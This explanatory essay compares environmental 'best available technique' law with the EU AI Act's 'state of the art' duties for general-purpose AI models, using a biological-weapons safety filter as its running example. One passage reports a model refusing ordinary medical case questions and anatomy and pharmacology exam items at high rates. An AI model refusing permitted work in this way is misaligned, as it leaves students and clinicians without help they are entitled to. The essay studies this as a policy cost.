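# Legal duties to use the best available AI safety techniques

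## What does it mean to require the best available technique?

Best available techniques (BAT) are the most effective methods of preventing harm that an industry can feasibly use and afford. For decades, environmental law has required factories and power stations to use these techniques or achieve the same results. The requirement tightens as techniques improve. In 2024 the European Union applied a related idea to artificial intelligence. Its AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable models to test them with methods that reflect "the state of the art", and a voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail.

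The models in question are general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks they weren't specifically built for. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this class once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. The Act calls the company that develops such a model and places it on the market a "provider"; outside EU law the usual word is "developer". A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk, such as filtering the model's answers or restricting who may use it.

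### The adoption problem

If one developer finds a reliable way to keep its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, a person who wants that help can still turn to another company's model. Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, said in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". Bad actors look for the most vulnerable model, so most of the technique's benefit comes only once the developers that lag behind on safety use it too.

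Developers adopt some techniques without any law requiring them. Gleave's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A developer who went without it would have a worse product. Gleave therefore urges researchers to invent safety methods so good that companies want them anyway. This works where a safety method also improves the product, but less well where it costs money, slows the model down or makes it less useful. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety to a stable climate, because a company bears the cost of its own safety measures, cannot capture all of the benefit, and can free-ride on what others do.

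A filter against weapons questions is one of the costly techniques. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how to build one. The researchers described harmful content in ordinary language and trained classifiers to recognise questions and answers that fit the description. Their sample list, on chemical weapons, runs from acquiring controlled chemicals through production and storage to loading them into a munition. Other developers can now get a similar filter ready-made. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents one with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Its list of forbidden topics includes enhancing pathogens and bypassing biosafety.

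A required safety technique may make a model refuse legitimate questions. According to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 refused standard cases of inherited metabolic disease and exam questions in anatomy and pharmacology, at rates well above the average of under 5% of sessions that Anthropic reports for its biology and chemistry filter. Outside testing could not determine whether that filter caused the refusals. If it did, a medical student has a reason to prefer a competitor's model without such a filter.

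A developer that runs a safety filter can lose customers to competitors that don't. A legal duty to use the best available technique is one way to address this, because every developer would have to run a filter about as good as the best.

### Four ways to write the rule

Lawmakers can write such a duty in several ways, and the wording settles who has to know what.

The simplest way to require a technique is to name it in the law. For the filter, the rule might be that every developer must screen all questions and answers with a classifier trained on a written list of forbidden biological topics. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a comparable example, a rule that developers must fine-tune their models with human feedback. The developer knows exactly what to do, and an inspector need only check that the technique is in use. But Schuett and colleagues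 also warn that specific rules can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. A developer can comply with a bad filter, and the law goes on requiring the old method after somebody invents a better one.

A regulator can instead measure the best filters in operation and make their results the minimum for all developers. Suppose the best filter stops 98 of every 100 test attempts to get help with a pathogen, and wrongly refuses one harmless biology question in 200 (the figures are invented). The rule would then require those two results and let developers choose the method. Lawyers call a required result a performance standard. This one is also a technology-based standard, because the regulator takes the numbers from what a good technique achieves and doesn't have to decide whether two successful attempts in 100 are tolerable. The minimum means little if two competent testers get different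 scores for the same filter.

Under a risk-based standard, the legislature or the regulator decides how much risk of a biological attack is tolerable, and the developer must stay below that level by whatever means it chooses. This can be far stricter than a technology-based standard, because a developer may not release a model that remains too dangerous even with the best filter. It can also be far laxer if the rule counts only the risk a model adds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the Beam model's biological-weapons risk as "Limited" on the ground that the model adds nothing material to what open-weight models already offer. Under an added-risk rule, a developer with such a finding owes no further protection, even if a good filter costs little, whereas a technology-based rule would still require the filter. This difference is serious for the adoption problem, because under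 an added-risk rule each unprotected model that anyone can download makes the next one easier to justify.

The remaining option is to require a filter that reflects "the state of the art" without defining the phrase. Such wording is a dynamic reference, meaning that what it requires changes as practice changes, and parliament does not have to amend the law. But the developer still has to work out which filters qualify, followed by the regulator and, in a dispute, a court.

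Schuett and colleagues discuss the wider choice between specific rules and broad principles. They recommend that governments start mostly with principles, closely monitor how developers comply, and make the requirements more specific over time. Their advice assumes that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. A critic could dispute these assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be preferable if they are wrong.

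### The Alkali Acts

Britain's alkali works were slow to adopt a remedy for their pollution in the nineteenth century, and Parliament responded with a law that combined a required result with open wording. The works turned salt into soda for glass and soap. By the 1850s, according to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*, they were releasing about 115,000 tons of acid gas a year, which ruined woodland and lowered the value of estates. William Gossage, an alkali manufacturer in Worcestershire, had already invented a tower in 1836 that condensed the gas almost completely.

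Accounts differ on how widely the tower was used before legislation. Pontin argues in *Nuisance Law, Regulation, and the Invention of Prototypical Pollution Abatement Technology* that by 1860 many works, perhaps most, condensed their emissions because neighbours sued and the owners had to clean up or close. The Environmental Chemistry Group gives the lawsuits less credit, saying that most failed because it was hard to prove whose gas had done the damage. On both accounts, some works continued to pollute. The Alkali Act of 1863, based on Gossage's invention, required all works to condense 95% of the gas, which made what one manufacturer had shown to be possible the minimum for the industry.

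An amending Act of 1874 replaced the percentage, which inspectors found hard to assess, with a limit on the acid in each cubic foot of escaping air. It also introduced a duty to use the "best practicable means" of preventing air pollution. Pontin gives this date for the duty, but the Environmental Chemistry Group credits the Act of 1881, which Pontin says extended the duty to water and land. The Acts never defined the phrase and nobody litigated it, so the inspectors decided what it meant. This suited Robert Angus Smith, the first chief inspector, and his successor, Alfred Fletcher. They described the standard as "an elastic band" that an inspector could keep tight as knowledge grew, and Fletcher objected to fixed limits because they gave manufacturers no reason to improve.

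The standard did not always tighten as techniques improved. In 1886 a physicist tried electrostatic precipitation, which uses an electric charge to pull dust out of flue gas, at a lead works in Chester. Fletcher took an interest in it for cement works, whose dust was a notorious nuisance, but the inspectorate did not adopt it as the best practicable means for that industry until 1935. Pontin blames the delay on slow inspectors as well as the industry's resistance. Britain had separate laws on coal smoke, which the historian Stephen Mosley judges to have protected people very little before 1956. He counts an ambiguous "best practicable means" clause among their fundamental flaws.

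The US Congress began writing "best available" standards into federal air and water pollution law in the 1970s, and European directives followed from 1984. Britain kept its older phrase until 1990, when it adopted the European formula "best available techniques not entailing excessive costs". Pontin recalls environmental lawyers joking that in practice this meant the "cheapest available technology not incurring prosecution".

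The EU's 2010 Industrial Emissions Directive drops "excessive costs" from the standard's name but still includes cost in its definition. "Available" techniques are those that an industry could adopt under economically and technically viable conditions. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, and "techniques" covers how people design, run and close a plant as well as the equipment inside it.

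### The Kalkar scale

Open wording in a law leaves unclear how advanced a safety method must be. A method may be routine across an industry, used by only one or two advanced firms, or described only in the scientific literature. The German Constitutional Court set out a scale for distinguishing these levels in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), and lawyers still use it.

The case concerned a fast breeder, a type of nuclear reactor that produces plutonium, at Kalkar. The authorities granted a first partial construction permit in December 1972, and the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An appeal court thought that parliament should have given more concrete criteria for such a dangerous machine, but the Constitutional Court upheld the Act.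 It reasoned that open terms leave agencies and courts to give the law specific content and keep it current. It also held that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and safety, and that open wording gives fundamental rights a "dynamic protection".

The court compared the Act's formula with two less demanding ones. It discussed the most demanding level only briefly, so the point about feasibility comes from Schmitz's study of IT security law, *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*. The table's last column applies the scale to the biological-weapons filter.

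| Level | What counts | What the regulator must establish | The filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Techniques that have stood the test of practice, even if better ones exist | The majority opinion among practitioners | Most developers' engineers regard such a filter as normal practice |
| State of the art | Advanced techniques suitable for practical use, with or without general acceptance | That the technique works and that firms can obtain it, even if experts disagree | One filter blocks clearly more than the usual kind, and other developers could run it |
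| State of science and technology | Precautions that the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | What that knowledge requires, but not that anyone can yet build it | Research shows that no filter is enough and that the model itself must lack the knowledge |

Generally accepted rules are the easiest to prove. A regulator can ask practitioners or point to a published technical standard. Schmitz notes that German law presumes, unless shown otherwise, that the standards published by the standards body DIN express generally accepted rules. The drawback, as the court observed, is that majority opinion lags behind technology.

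The "state of the art" standard removes the lag but makes the facts harder to establish. An agency can no longer just find out what most practitioners think, and in Schmitz's account it has to engage with the technicians' own disputes. Germany's IT security agency, the BSI, considers a general and conclusive definition impossible and suggests looking at national and international standards, including DIN's, or at models that have proved successful in practice. This advice fits poorly with the presumption about DIN norms, because a firm that meets a published standard may have shown only that it follows generally accepted rules.

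Under a standard based on the state of science and technology, an operator should get no licence if science shows a precaution to be necessary but nobody can yet build it, because the operator cannot then take "every necessary precaution". The court accepted, however, that authorities may license a plant even if they cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty, provided that the probability of damage is as low as possible. The worse the possible harm, the lower that probability must be.

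BAT belongs at about the middle of the scale. Germany's pollution statute uses both "state of the art" and "best available techniques", and Schmitz reports a consensus that "state of the art" demands at least as much. A Swiss legal opinion, BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, describes the state of the art as a technique that firms can use in practice on economically acceptable terms. The test is objective, so a firm's own lack of money does not change what the state of the art is, although under many statutes cost counts separately in deciding which measures are appropriate. Schmitz adds that a tool may not count as available if its sole vendor offers it to competitors only on abusive terms. In AI, the same doubt would apply to a filter that one developer keeps to itself.

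A technique's place on the scale can change over time. Schmitz cites a life cycle from TeleTrusT, a German IT security association, in which a measure begins as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, becomes a generally accepted rule as it spreads, and drops out once it loses recognition. Filters of the kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* appeared in a research paper in January 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic had a biology and chemistry classifier on a commercial model, and HaloGuard was available to download. By the market test, these filters are state of the art. A regulator would need to know what most developers' engineers think of them before calling them generally accepted, and would need evidence that other developers can match Anthropic's filter before requiring one as good.

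Schmitz argues that the scale can be used in EU law as well as German law because it does not depend on any particular technology. But EU legislation has not adopted it. EU acts on data protection, medical devices, machinery and many other subjects use the phrase "state of the art" without a common definition, and its meaning in the AI Act may not match the middle level of the Kalkar scale.

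## How does environmental law turn "best available" into a binding limit?

Environmental regulators turn "best available" into numbers. They collect data on how well plants in an industry control pollution, choose a benchmark from it, and set a limit in a regulation or permit, such as a maximum amount of dust per cubic metre of flue gas. Plant owners then have a figure to meet instead of a phrase to interpret. Legal systems differ in which plants they use to set the benchmark and in how far regulators can relax it because of cost.

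### Water: the average of the best, then the best

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 prohibits factories from discharging pollutants into the country's waters except as the Act allows. The U.S. Code's *Effluent limitations* section required existing factories to meet limits based on the "best practicable control technology currently available" by 1 July 1977, and after that to meet limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable".

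The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limits one industry at a time. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, the agency gathers information on an industry's practices, waste water, treatment technologies and finances. It then picks a model technology and bases the limits on how well that technology performs. The limits don't depend on the condition of the river that receives the waste water, because separate rules protect particular rivers and lakes.

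EPA traditionally bases "best practicable" limits on the average of the best performance by plants of various ages, sizes and processes. If a whole industry performs badly, EPA may set a stricter limit than any plant now meets, provided the industry could practically apply the better technology. EPA bases "best available" limits on the best performance that the industry can economically achieve. As an invented example, suppose that an industry's well-run plants discharge an average of 25 milligrams of a toxic metal per litre, and that one plant with an extra treatment stage discharges 5. The "best practicable" limit would be about 25, and the "best available" limit could be 5 if EPA found that the industry could afford the extra stage.

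Cost also counts differently at the two stages. Under the guidelines section of the U.S. Code, EPA must consider the total cost of the best practicable technology in relation to the benefits of the cleaner water. For the best available technology, cost is only one factor EPA must take into account, along with others such as the age of equipment and the energy treatment uses. A third standard, for conventional pollutants such as suspended solids and grease, has its own test of whether the cost is reasonable. The court in *BP Exploration Oil v United States EPA* quoted a congressional committee's view that the programme could not work without a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits.

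Judges have given EPA wide discretion in applying these tests. In one case published by Justia, companies challenged "best practicable" limits that would double their industry's spending on removing conventional pollutants. The court held that the cost was not high enough to make EPA's decision arbitrary, and that EPA could decide for itself where the returns from further treatment start to diminish. It also rejected the opposite complaint, that EPA had used unreasonably weak statistical criteria to decide which plants belonged in the "average of the best". Including mediocre plants in that group produces a weaker limit from the same formula.

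New factories face a stricter test because they can build in good treatment from the start. Under the U.S. Code's *National standards of performance* section, their limits reflect the greatest reduction in pollution achievable with the best available "demonstrated" technology, and EPA can prohibit any discharge where practicable. For industries with no national guideline, the official who writes a factory's permit sets technology-based limits using "best professional judgment".

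### Air permits: starting from the top

The Clean Air Act relies much more on decisions about individual plants. In areas with acceptable air, a company needs a permit based on "best available control technology" to build a large new plant or make major changes to an old one. The duty usually applies to plants that emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons in certain industries. The permitting authority, often a state agency, must set a limit that reflects the greatest emissions reduction achievable at that plant, after considering energy, environmental and economic impacts.

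New plants must also meet national standards, but these are only a minimum. An early guideline archived in EPA (2015) gives two reasons why a permit may have to be stricter. First, EPA sets the national standards at a level that every new plant in an industry can reasonably meet, although some could do better. Second, EPA lacks the staff to update the standards as fast as technology improves.

At first, companies analysed their options from the bottom up, beginning with the legal minimum and considering whether to go beyond it. An EPA task force concluded in 1986 that many of these analyses were inadequate. According to a background statement from EPA (2015), the task force saw two remedies. The agency could supervise the existing approach more closely, or reverse the order and rely on the new method to produce better results. In the meantime, the head of EPA ruled in a waste incinerator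 case that the applicant had to show why it should not use the most effective technology. EPA adopted the reversed, "top-down" method in December 1987. The Clean Air Act doesn't require this method, but EPA has long preferred it.

A draft manual from EPA (1990) divides the analysis into five steps:

1. The applicant lists every available control option. The list includes technologies in use abroad and those that work on similar emissions in other industries. It need not include a technology that nobody has yet used at full scale.
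2. The applicant removes options that are technically infeasible, and must document the physical, chemical or engineering reason. If another plant's permit already requires an option, the authority will usually assume that it is feasible.
3. The applicant ranks the remaining options by how much pollution they remove, with the most effective at the top.
4. The applicant examines the energy, environmental and economic impacts of the top option. If these make it inappropriate for the plant, the applicant records why and moves down to the next one.
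5. The most effective option that the applicant has not eliminated becomes the best available control technology, if the authority agrees.

The manual illustrates the first step with a factory that wants to coat electronic resistors. The applicant finds four ways to reduce solvent fumes: water-based paint, paint with less solvent, an electrostatic spray that wastes less paint, and equipment that captures and treats the fumes. Nobody has used water-based paint on anything similar, but makers of similar components have recently succeeded with the low-solvent paint. The capture equipment comes from factories that coat different products but produce similar fumes. Three of the methods can be combined, which brings the total to eight options. A less thorough applicant might have listed only the methods that other resistor factories use.

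Because the review starts with the top option, missing evidence counts against an applicant that wants something weaker. That applicant must make a case on the public record against every option above the one it proposes, while an applicant that proposes the top option does not have to supply detailed cost figures for the others. This puts the work on the party that knows the plant best, but it relies on the authority's ability to spot a padded cost estimate or a missing option.

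EPA has not normally used the duty to redesign projects, so a company that proposes a coal-fired power station has not had to consider a gas turbine instead, even though gas would pollute less. States may consider a wider range of alternatives if they wish. How the authority defines the project can therefore affect the final emissions more than anything in the five steps.

In areas where the air fails national standards, new plants must meet the "lowest achievable emission rate". The U.S. Code defines this as the stricter of two limits. One is the tightest limit for that kind of plant in any state's official plan, unless the owner shows that it can't be achieved. The other is the tightest limit that any such plant achieves in practice. The definition doesn't mention cost, so a company that proposes a plant in a polluted part of Texas may have to match the emission rate of a single plant in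 California, even if doing so is expensive.

### Hazardous pollutants: a floor that cost cannot lower

Until 1990, US law took a risk-based approach to hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and mercury compounds. EPA issued standards for only seven substances in two decades, according to Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*. A federal appeals court opinion, published on FindLaw, attributes this to uncertainty over which pollutants endanger health. An agency that has to establish a safe level before it can regulate a pollutant may never finish setting standards.

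Congress responded by naming well over 100 substances itself and switching to technology-based standards. Under the hazardous-pollutant section of the U.S. Code, EPA had to issue standards for at least 40 categories of plant within two years and for all listed categories within ten. The main duties apply to plants that can emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed substance, or 25 tons of several together. A separate provision covers any serious risk that remains after plants meet the technology-based limits.

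The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to EPA's rules, says these standards generally require plants to be at least as clean as their peers. EPA sets them in two stages, first calculating a floor, which is the weakest limit the law allows. For existing plants in a category of 30 or more, the floor is the average emission limitation achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. In a smaller category, it is the average of the best five. A new plant must at least match the best-controlled similar plant.

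Suppose that an industry has 50 plants and that the six cleanest emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 units of a pollutant for each ton of product. Six is 12 percent of 50, so EPA averages those figures:

(2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4) ÷ 6 = 3

The floor is 3 units for existing plants and 2 for new ones. Any of the other 44 plants that emit more than 3 units would have to come down to 3, and so would the two plants that emit 4, even though they are among the six cleanest in the country. The floor does not depend on whether the 44 plants can reach 3 cheaply.

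With only 20 plants and the same leaders, EPA would average the best five, and the floor would be 2.8. In an industry with five plants, EPA would average all of them. The worst plants would have to improve, but the floor would be no stricter than the industry's present average. Few companies develop the most capable AI models, so a legislature that copied the formula for them would have the same problem.

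Several details affect which plants count among the best. For the larger categories, EPA considers only plants for which it has emissions information. If it had data on 25 of the 50 plants, it would average the best three. It also leaves out plants that have only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate, so one company's improvement does not immediately tighten the floor for everyone. EPA may also divide an industry by class, type or size. If the six cleanest plants all burn gas, a separate category for coal-burning plants would have a floor based on the cleanest coal-burning plants, and that floor might be much weaker.

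At the second stage, EPA considers whether plants can go beyond the floor, and it now takes into account cost, energy use and environmental effects other than air pollution. If a new kind of filter could cut emissions from 3 units to 1, EPA would have to decide whether the extra reduction was achievable at an acceptable cost. It could reject the filter as too expensive, but it could not use the same argument to raise the limit from 3 to 5. The D.C. Circuit (2013) describes the same two stages in the related rules for waste incinerators.

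One objection to the floor is that a plant's emissions depend on more than its equipment. A cement plant may emit little mercury because the limestone in its quarry contains little. The floor still reflects that plant's emissions, even though a competitor with a different quarry can't buy the same advantage. With this formula, EPA doesn't have to argue about what each plant could achieve in theory, but the result can be harsh on owners whose circumstances differ from those of the cleanest plants, unless EPA puts them in a separate category.

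### The allowance for normal variation

A plant's emissions vary with its raw materials, the weather and the state of its equipment. A plant that averages 3 units will exceed 3 on many days when nothing has gone wrong. If EPA made 3 the limit for every test, even the plants used to calculate it would regularly break the law. EPA therefore sets the limit at the average plus an allowance for this variation.

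The usual method is called the upper prediction limit. It estimates a level that a future test at plants like the best performers should stay below 99 times out of 100. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

limit = average + t × √(s² × (1/n + 1/m))

Here *n* is the number of past test results, *s*² is their variance (a measure of how widely they scatter), and *m* is the number of runs that inspectors average in a future compliance test. The multiplier *t* comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when there are fewer past results.

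If the six figures above are test results and a compliance test averages three runs, the variance is 0.8 and *t* is about 3.37. The allowance is then about 2.1 units, which raises the limit from 3 to about 5.1. If EPA had 60 results with the same average and variance, *t* would fall to about 2.39 and the limit would be about 4.3. More data can therefore make a limit stricter even if no plant has become cleaner.

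A limit of 5.1 is higher than any of the six results that produced it. That seems at odds with a law about what the best performers achieve on average, and environmental groups challenged the method. In its 2013 incinerator decision, the D.C. Circuit required EPA to explain how the method reflected the average of the best plants. The court accepted the method in *American Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2016). The reasoning is sensible if the results vary because of ordinary operation. But when EPA pools results from several plants, some of the variation comes from lasting differences between them, so the allowance for variation permits weaker overall performance as well as occasional bad results.

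### The EU: from data collection to permit

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive (*Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2010, as amended in 2024) leaves more to negotiation. It requires large industrial plants and big pig and poultry farms to have a permit or, in some cases, a registration to operate. Its definitions of "best", "available" and "techniques" add to the outline of BAT given earlier. "Best" expressly includes protecting human health and the climate. An "available" technique must have reached a scale at which the industry can use it, and its costs and advantages both count. It may come from outside the EU if the operator has reasonable access to it. "Techniques" also includes how a plant is built and maintained.

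The definitions contain no emission figures. Those come from the Seville process, named after the Spanish city where a bureau of the European Commission's research service runs it. The bureau convenes a working group of experts from national governments, industry, environmental organisations and the Commission. The group chooses which pollutants and processes to study, and plants fill in questionnaires about their techniques, emissions and operating conditions. The bureau's staff compare the data and write drafts, and the group comments on these before it meets to settle the conclusions.

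The result is a BAT reference document for the industry. It describes the techniques plants use, their current emissions and consumption, and the options the group considered. It also covers "emerging techniques", which are promising but not yet commercially developed. The legally important part is the BAT conclusions, which identify the best available techniques and the emission levels that go with them. National representatives vote on the conclusions, and the Commission then adopts them as a binding decision. Authorities generally have four years to update existing permits to match.

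BAT conclusions usually give a range instead of a single number, covering what plants achieve under normal operating conditions with one or more of the best available techniques, averaged over a stated period. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which revised the earlier law, justifies ranges by the differences between installations of the same type. A range also accommodates some of the variation that EPA handles with a statistical allowance. But the official who writes the permit must then decide where in the range to set the limit, and the plant may be a large local employer.

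Suppose the range for dust is 2 to 10 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the earlier version of the directive, an authority could set the limit at 10. Authorities usually chose the top of the range, according to EcoPolitic's *3 main updates in the EU Directive on industrial pollution*. A plant whose filter could easily reach 4 therefore had no legal reason to run it that well.

The 2024 revision requires the authority to consider the whole range and set the strictest limit that the installation can achieve by applying BAT. The operator has to assess whether it can meet the strict end. In the dust example, the authority might set the limit at 4. EUTurbines, EUGINE and EUROMOT (2024), three trade associations for makers of engines and turbines, stress that the new wording does not require authorities to choose the lowest figure in every case. That reading is correct, because the text ties the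 limit to what the particular installation can achieve. The change is still substantial, because an operator that wants a limit of 10 now has to show why it can't meet a stricter one.

An authority may also grant a derogation, which is permission to exceed the range. It must first find that the cost of meeting the range would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit because of the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics. An owner's lack of money is not one of these grounds. The EU considers cost twice, first for the industry when the working group decides which techniques are available, and again for an individual plant that seeks a derogation.

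The process depends heavily on companies' own data. Industry experts know the most about costs and performance, but they have an interest in a lenient range. The 2024 revision encourages environmental organisations to take part and gives the EU's chemicals agency a formal role in preparing the reference documents. It also provides for rules on handling confidential business information, which participants may not pass to companies or trade associations with an economic interest in the industry. Without such protection, a company with an unusually clean process would have a reason to withhold its best results.

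The revision adds binding ranges for the use of resources such as water, where the data are good enough. It took effect in August 2024, but the European Union gave member states until 1 July 2026 to write it into national law, and some transitional deadlines run until September 2036. Most of the evidence now available on EU permits therefore reflects the older, more lenient rule.

### Where cost enters

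The table compares the standards described so far. Cost matters most where an official must compare it with the benefits, and least where the law bases the limit on what another plant has already achieved.

| Standard | Benchmark | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|
| US water, best practicable technology | Average of the best plants | EPA compares total cost with benefits |
| US water, best available technology | Best performance that the industry can afford | EPA takes cost into account but need not compare it with benefits |
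| US air, best available control technology | Most effective option left after the five steps | An applicant can show that an option costs too much at its plant |
| US air, lowest achievable emission rate | Strictest limit in a state plan or in practice | None in the definition |
| US hazardous pollutants, floor | Best 12 percent or best five; best similar plant for new plants | None |
| US hazardous pollutants, beyond the floor | Greatest achievable reduction | EPA takes cost into account |
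| EU, BAT | Range that plants achieve with BAT | Part of the definition of "available", and again in derogations |

A standard without a cost test can still be affordable, because at least one plant has met the benchmark and stayed in business. But that plant may have had cheaper fuel or a newer building than its competitors. A standard with a cost test avoids that problem but gives companies a reason to exaggerate their costs, so the regulator has to check their figures.

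### Results, devices and measurement

Regulators study particular devices to set a limit, but the law usually requires companies only to meet the limit, not to use those devices. EPA bases its wastewater limits on a model technology but does not require factories to install it. A company can use a cheaper method, or one it invented, as long as its wastewater meets the limits.

This also makes it easier to regulate an industry whose best technology belongs to one company. The hazardous-pollutant section of the U.S. Code bars EPA's emission measures from compromising patents, trade secrets or other intellectual property. EPA can still require other plants to match the cleanest one, but without making its owner reveal how its equipment works. Competitors must then buy the technology or find another way to get the same result, and the limit doesn't guarantee that they can do either.

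A limit on results works only if inspectors can measure the results. In US water law, a numerical limit is enforceable only if EPA has approved a test method for the pollutant. EPA publishes these methods so that different laboratories measure a pollutant in the same way. The EU's conclusions on best available techniques also specify the monitoring for each emission level. The counterpart for an AI safety filter would be an agreed set of test attacks.

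Some pollution is not measured because it never passes through a pipe or chimney. If EPA finds that it cannot feasibly set or enforce an emission limit for a hazardous pollutant, it may prescribe equipment or working practices instead. A rule that prescribes equipment must also ensure that the owner operates and maintains it properly. A company may use another method if it shows that the method reduces emissions at least as much. Permit writers have a similar option under the air permit programme, and for water pollution they can prescribe management practices when numerical limits are infeasible.

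Coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking, show how regulators can combine these approaches. Toxic gas leaks from the many doors and lids along a row of ovens, so no inspector can measure it all at one outlet. Congress therefore set limits that an inspector can check by counting. At most 8 percent of the doors, 1 percent of the lids and 5 percent of the pipes that carry gas away may leak, and visible emissions may last no more than 16 seconds each time workers load an oven. Congress also told EPA to write rules on cleaning the doors and, where effective and affordable, sealing them with a particular compound. The counts only stand in for the amount of gas that escapes, and a few bad leaks could do more harm than many slight ones. But inspectors can check the counts, and owners know what they have to do.

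### Evidence on pollution and costs

Researchers have found large reductions in pollution under the US laws, but they have had trouble separating the effect of technology-based limits from that of the laws' other provisions. In *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*, Keiser and Shapiro (2019) used 50 million readings from 240,000 monitoring sites and found that the share of US waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. To find the cause, they compared the water upstream and downstream of city sewage works before and after the works received federal grants.

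The grants reduced pollution, at a cost of about $1.5 million to make one mile of river fit for fishing for a year. Homes near the cleaner rivers gained less in value than the grants cost, though house prices may not reflect some benefits, such as health effects that buyers don't know about. The cost estimate is for subsidised city sewage works, so a regulator can't use it to work out what factories paid to meet their own limits.

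*Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2018) found that US manufacturers' air pollution emissions fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2008 while their output grew. Most of the fall came from factories making the same products with less pollution. Using an economic model, Shapiro and Walker attributed most of the fall in emissions to environmental regulation, whose burden on manufacturers was equivalent to a pollution tax that doubled over the period. This is fairly strong evidence that regulation as a whole worked. But the model infers the strength of regulation from companies' behaviour, and it cannot separate the effects of technology-based limits from those of other measures, such as tradable pollution permits.

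Greenstone (2002) estimated the costs in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on Industrial Activity*, using 1.75 million observations of US factories to compare polluting industries in counties that failed federal air standards with those in counties that met them. Factories in the failing counties faced stricter rules, which from 1977 included the lowest achievable emission rate for large new plants. Between 1972 and 1987, those counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to the others. The national loss was probably smaller, because some production would have moved to counties with looser rules. A uniform national floor, like the one for hazardous pollutants, gives companies less reason to move within the country, though they could still move abroad.

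## What do the EU's AI rules require, and how are they enforced?

The EU's rules for the most capable AI models require some safety work to match the "state of the art" but let each provider decide which methods qualify. Environmental agencies, by contrast, study an industry's best plants and set a limit that other plants must meet. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises AI model providers, can challenge a provider's decision. The two sides can easily disagree, because EU texts define "state of the art" in more than one way.

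### The duties in the AI Act

Under Article 8 of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, human oversight and other matters, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This duty does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. For systems inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

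Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 55(1)(a) requires them to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The rest of Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure, but does not mention the state of the art. A provider must therefore use state-of-the-art methods to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, though the Act does not specify how advanced any filter against such help must be.

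### Two definitions that conflict

The AI Act does not define "state of the art", but the Commission did in its standardisation request, which asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems. It defined the phrase as a developed stage of technical capability that the field accepts as good practice. This need not include research that is still experimental.

The Code of Practice, the voluntary code that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, defines "state of the art" differently. The glossary of its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means what the providers of the most capable models accept at the time as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic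 risk.

If every leading provider tests its models for dangerous biological knowledge by having experts question them for a week, this accepted method can be the state of the art under the standardisation request. It can't be under the Code, which treats methods that providers already accept as best practice and defines the state of the art as going beyond that. If one provider's researchers then devise a better test and try it twice, the standardisation request lets other companies ignore it as experimental, but the Code's definition may include it because it is at the forefront of research.

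The scale from the German *Kalkar* case shows how far apart the texts are.

| Text | Wording | Closest level on the Kalkar scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 8 | "Generally acknowledged state of the art" | Generally accepted rules, or slightly above |
| Standardisation request | Developed techniques that the field accepts as good practice | Generally accepted rules, or slightly above |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Reflecting the state of the art" | Unsettled |
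| Code, "best practice" | What the leading providers accept as best | Generally accepted rules, but within a very small group |
| Code, "state of the art" | The forefront, beyond best practice | State of the art, reaching towards the state of science and technology |

The words "generally acknowledged" bring Article 8 closer to the lowest level, since the German court's middle level does not require general acceptance. The Code's definition is closer to the top level, because it lacks the middle level's condition that a technique be suitable for practical use. But it does not reach the top level, because it requires providers to use techniques, which must therefore exist. If no existing technique makes the risk acceptable, a separate commitment on risk acceptance determines whether the provider may go ahead.

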